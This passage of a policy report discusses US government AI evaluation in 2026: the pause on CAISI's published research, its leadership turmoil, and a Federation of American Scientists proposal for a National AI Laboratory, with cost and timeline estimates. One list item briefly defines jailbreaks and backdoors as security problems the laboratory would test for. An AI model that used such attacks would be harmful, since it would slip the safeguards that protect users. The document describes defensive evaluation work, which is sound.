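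Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter released on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to let CAISI publish its research, arguing that it helps American developers of models and benchmarks. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites the centre's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, as an example of CAISI's work.

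The pause seems to have lasted, though it can't have covered everything. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's news pages include a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the reported order to stop. They also include an item on its successor, GLM-5.3, released in August, and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and evaluation.

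The most likely explanation is that the pause applies to American models, or to models the government sees before release, and that CAISI is still allowed to write about Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If so, the public can now learn about the security flaws CAISI finds in a Chinese model, but not whether it found similar flaws in American ones.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help attackers, and a company that shares an unreleased model expects the government to protect its trade secrets. These reasons justify removing details from reports, but not withholding CAISI's methods, its error bars or a short statement of its conclusions. The case for public funding is weaker if the public never sees the results, although the government could still use them for its own security decisions.

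### CAISI's independence, and work elsewhere at NIST

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after being chosen, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). ABC News reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. An evaluator who reports to political officials may still do honest work, but outsiders would find that hard to check, especially when they can't read the evaluations.

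In 2026 CAISI changed its name again, to CAISSI, apparently short for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST says the centre's mission includes opposing foreign rules that unnecessarily burden American technology and securing American "dominance" of international standards. These aims may conflict with scientific work that depends on other countries' trust. In November 2024 the centre founded an international network on AI measurement, whose members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The members have agreed on good practices for automated evaluations, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. They have less reason to accept American test methods if they suspect that the methods are meant to help American companies.

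Other measurement work at NIST has continued. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the agency launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July to grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. The evaluation resembles NIST's face recognition programme, which uses private test photographs, and is close to the measurement science that Kratsios supports. In August, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI, through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

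Companies are also doing some of the work. In October, the AI data company Scale published DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with the renamed centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark should help agencies judge the risks that AI models pose in chemistry, and the government might have struggled to build it alone. But Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so someone without a stake in the results should check the benchmark.

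The Federation of American Scientists has continued to look for a more independent arrangement. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) proposed a body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong, since CAISI also tests models, but a hospital or a foreign government cannot rely on a CAISI evaluation it is not allowed to read. The memo is not on Stephenson's publication list.

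## What would a National AI Laboratory do, cost and require?

In a February 2026 memo, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) asked the Department of Commerce to set up a National AI Laboratory (NAIL), whose staff would work outside the civil service. Nearly two fifths of the recommendations in the AI Action Plan involve Commerce, and FAS argued that no existing federal institution had the size, flexibility and expertise to carry them out. Stephenson's co-author was probably David W. Jacobs, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, since his FAS page also carries the memo's summary.

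### How a federally funded research centre works

NAIL would be a Federally Funded Research and Development Center (FFRDC). A federal agency sponsors and funds an FFRDC, while an outside organisation employs the staff and runs it under a long-term agreement. Commerce already sponsors one, the National Cybersecurity FFRDC, which the nonprofit MITRE runs.

The best-known example is probably NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages. NASA sets the strategic goals, and the laboratory can propose missions that serve them. In 2011 the National Academies recommended that NASA start bringing samples back from Mars. NASA decided to send a new rover and assigned the laboratory to build and operate it. FAS cites a panel of experts who thought the best sponsors choose the objectives and let the laboratory choose the methods. Commerce might ask whether a Chinese model contains hidden vulnerabilities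 and let NAIL decide how to look for them.

Pay is one of FAS's main reasons for wanting an outside operator. New PhDs who join AI companies often receive twice the maximum salary for most government employees, and senior researchers receive at least five times that maximum. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington at $195,200 in 2025. At those multiples, a new PhD could get about $390,000 in industry and a senior researcher at least nearly $1 million. Some researchers also hold shares in AI companies, which makes it harder for the government to employ them.

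FAS doesn't say how much NAIL would pay researchers. It relies partly on the work itself to attract them, pointing out that many senior researchers have looked for university jobs at much lower salaries because they want more freedom. At NAIL, they could work on basic questions and publish the answers without a commercial interest in the results.

The memo does not explain who could block a publication. This matters more since the reported halt to CAISI's public reports, because officials who stop their own centre from publishing could try to stop a contractor too. Commerce could reduce the risk by specifying in the agreement what NAIL may publish and on what grounds officials may withhold it.

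### What the laboratory would do

FAS gives NAIL four main tasks:

- Develop standard ways to evaluate and compare AI models that predict how well they will do real tasks.
- Use those methods to write AI standards, which FAS hopes would increase confidence in American products and help to export them.
- Look for security problems in American and foreign models. These include jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), backdoors (hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), leaks of sensitive data, and tampering with the data that developers use for training.
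- Advise on whether a model or chip is capable enough to justify export controls.

Predicting real performance is the hardest task scientifically, and the others partly depend on it. Researchers could score 20 coding assistants on a test, follow them in software companies for six months, and check whether the high scorers caused fewer faults. They would then have to repeat the study with new assistants, because the test could have predicted the results for the first 20 by chance.

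FAS wants NAIL to combine this slow research with quick work, such as regular evaluations of new models and a rapid response to security scares. The lab would also help agencies write guidelines for buying AI and train people to use AI tools. The basic research is partly meant to attract top researchers, but urgent requests could easily take up their time.

### Two sizes, and what they might cost

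The smaller option is a prototype called the Testbed for AI Competitiveness and Knowledge (TACK). It would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars per year", about as much as the cybersecurity centre. FAS accepts that TACK couldn't cover all of Commerce's needs, but thinks it could do useful work and show whether a larger laboratory would be worthwhile.

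FAS compares the full laboratory with the Software Engineering Institute, a defence FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University that has roughly 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for everything, including offices and equipment. This is less than the top ordinary federal salary, so the institute's typical employee must earn far less than a leading AI company pays. If NAIL competed on pay, it would cost considerably more per person.

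As a check, the table applies IFP's cost estimates for CAISI to laboratories of 100 and 700 people. IFP estimates that a technical employee at CAISI would cost about $350,000 a year in salary and overheads, and it adds a further 8% of the staff and overhead budget for computing. The totals in the table are new, rough calculations, not estimates by FAS or IFP.

| Cost per person | 100 staff | 100 staff plus 8% for computing | 700 staff | 700 staff plus 8% for computing |
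|---|---|---|---|---|
| $186,000 (Software Engineering Institute) | $19 million | $20 million | $130 million | $140 million |
| $350,000 (IFP) | $35 million | $38 million | $245 million | $265 million |

The lower row probably overstates the cost of a laboratory with many administrative staff, but it is based on federal salaries. If 10 of the 100 people were senior researchers paid five times the federal maximum and 30 were new PhDs paid twice the maximum, the total would rise by about $14 million to around $52 million. FAS's price for TACK is therefore plausible, but $130 million looks low for a full laboratory of 700 people with many AI specialists.

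Computing could also take more than 8% of the budget. FAS expects evaluations to need millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. Training an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions, so FAS would have NAIL experiment mostly on existing models and train only small ones to keep the budget down.

### The legal steps

Commerce would have to meet the federal acquisition rules for a new FFRDC. FAS lists four requirements and explains how it thinks Commerce could meet them:

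- Existing sources cannot meet the need effectively. FAS replies that other FFRDCs concentrate on defence, cybersecurity or scientific discovery, and that companies and universities do only some of the necessary research.
- The government has enough expertise to judge the centre's work. FAS gives this job to CAISI.
- The agency provides reasonably steady support. FAS acknowledges that this may require continuing money from Congress.
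- An autonomous organisation, or a separate unit of a larger one, runs the centre in the public interest and without conflicts of interest. FAS thinks many universities and nonprofits have the expertise but doesn't recommend one. An evaluator that already works for AI companies might know the subject best and still fail this requirement.

The answer about CAISI is weaker now than it was in February. According to ABC News, the centre has lost two directors since April, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce may still have enough experts to oversee a laboratory, but it would need to show who they are.

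Commerce would also have to publish at least three notices over 90 days, in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website, inviting comments on the plan. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, would review it. Commerce would then sign a renewable agreement of up to five years with the operator.

### Could it open in time?

FAS wants Commerce to establish NAIL within two years of the memo, by February 2028. NAIL's closest precedent is the cybersecurity centre. Commerce published its first notice of that centre on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE about 17 months later, on 24 September 2014. To meet the NAIL deadline at the same pace, Commerce would need to publish its first notice by early September 2026.

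There are no reports that Commerce has announced a plan to sponsor the laboratory or that Congress has taken up the proposal. If Commerce published a notice in January 2027, a 17-month process would end in June 2028, and the operator would still need to hire staff. Starting with TACK might not help much, since the cybersecurity centre is about the same size.

Seventeen months is a long time in AI, as the events of 2026 show. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and said the model could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. If Commerce had started work on NAIL the day the memo came out, it would still have been in the 90-day notice period at that point. IFP describes the government's response to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5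 as hurried, and says the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still lacked access to Mythos weeks after its release. Commerce needs people it can call on now for such emergencies.

Working through an existing institution can be slow too. DualChem, a 600-question chemistry benchmark, came out 20 months after CAISI and Scale announced their partnership, according to FedScoop. NAIL would be too late to evaluate the models of 2026, but it could be useful for research that takes years, such as finding out which tests predict performance in real use.

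### A larger CAISI instead

FAS considers giving CAISI more money instead, but says federal rules would still slow its hiring and limit what it can pay staff. FAS would rather have a larger CAISI oversee NAIL and a NIST Foundation raise private funds.

IFP estimated the funding CAISI would need for its work under the Action Plan. It put the centre's current funding at about $15 million a year, including a temporary loan from another government fund. A "limited" CAISI would need $26 million for basic evaluations and standards, while an "equipped" one would need up to $84 million to carry out all its tasks under the plan. The larger budget includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to run evaluations and follow AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing results, international standards and work with industry, and $3.5 million to bring experts into government. The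 remaining $32 million or so would cover costs such as management, support staff, contracts and computing.

IFP's plan would be faster because Commerce wouldn't have to create a new institution. Most of the money could come from within NIST. IFP says the agency's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of an account of about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would divert about 9% of that discretionary money from other NIST research. Pay may also be less of an obstacle than FAS suggests, since NIST can pay some senior scientists more than the ordinary maximum.

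Congress has moved cautiously towards this option. Roll Call reported that the House science committee's bill to establish CAISI in law would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which is less than IFP's limited version would need. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

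Strengthening CAISI first makes sense. It could take on urgent evaluations within months, and Commerce would need its expertise to supervise NAIL anyway. The best reason to add an FFRDC later is independence from politicians, which a bigger budget for CAISI would not provide. That independence would be limited, though, because NAIL's sponsor would still approve its work and renew its contract.

### Overlap, micromanagement and mission creep

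FAS acknowledges that Commerce would have to separate NAIL's work clearly from the cybersecurity centre's. It sees less overlap with the Software Engineering Institute, which focuses on defence, or with the Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories, which are mainly interested in AI as an aid to scientific discovery.

NIST has since made the boundaries harder to draw by launching its AI Technology Evaluation. The programme starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). It doesn't cover most of NAIL's proposed work, particularly on security and export controls, but a budget official could reasonably ask why NIST can't expand it. Commerce would need a good answer to satisfy the acquisition rules.

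The memo also warns that when the Department of Energy increased oversight of its FFRDCs after concerns about how it managed them, the change led to complaints about micromanagement and lost flexibility. It adds that other FFRDCs have drifted beyond their original missions, and that critics have questioned whether agencies properly consider alternatives before renewing contracts. NAIL seems especially open to mission creep because its proposed work already ranges from basic research to staff training. Limiting the initial agreement to measurement and security testing would make it easier for Commerce to judge whether the laboratory was succeeding.

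### Existing centres as assessors

A quicker option is to use the FFRDCs the government already has. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), FAS fellow Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes that they carry out evaluations under the June executive order on advanced AI. The order makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA also helps write the classified benchmarks for that decision, and Liu argues that someone outside the agency should check the results.

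Liu suggests four possible assessors, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute. A developer would volunteer a model, and the Department of Defense would assign it to one of the assessors under an existing agreement. The assessor would test the model on isolated computers, keep full records, and report that the model was above the threshold, that it was below it, or that the result was too uncertain to tell. The NSA director would still make the final decision.

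In the memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu suggests budgeting $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. By a rough estimate, 38 to 58 full-time technical staff would cover an initial 15 to 30 evaluations a year. The budget comes to more than $500,000 per person, well above IFP's figure, but it includes secure facilities and a lot of computing. Liu says the Department of Defense would have to produce a firm estimate.

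Liu prefers these centres to CAISI because CAISI is too small to complete so many evaluations within the order's 30-day window. Congress's auditors have criticised FFRDCs for uncompetitive contracts and mission creep, but Liu replies that these problems don't make the centres less technically capable.

The plan would give the government independent assessors much sooner than NAIL could. It also weakens FAS's claim that existing centres can't do the work, though only for classified tests of cyber abilities.
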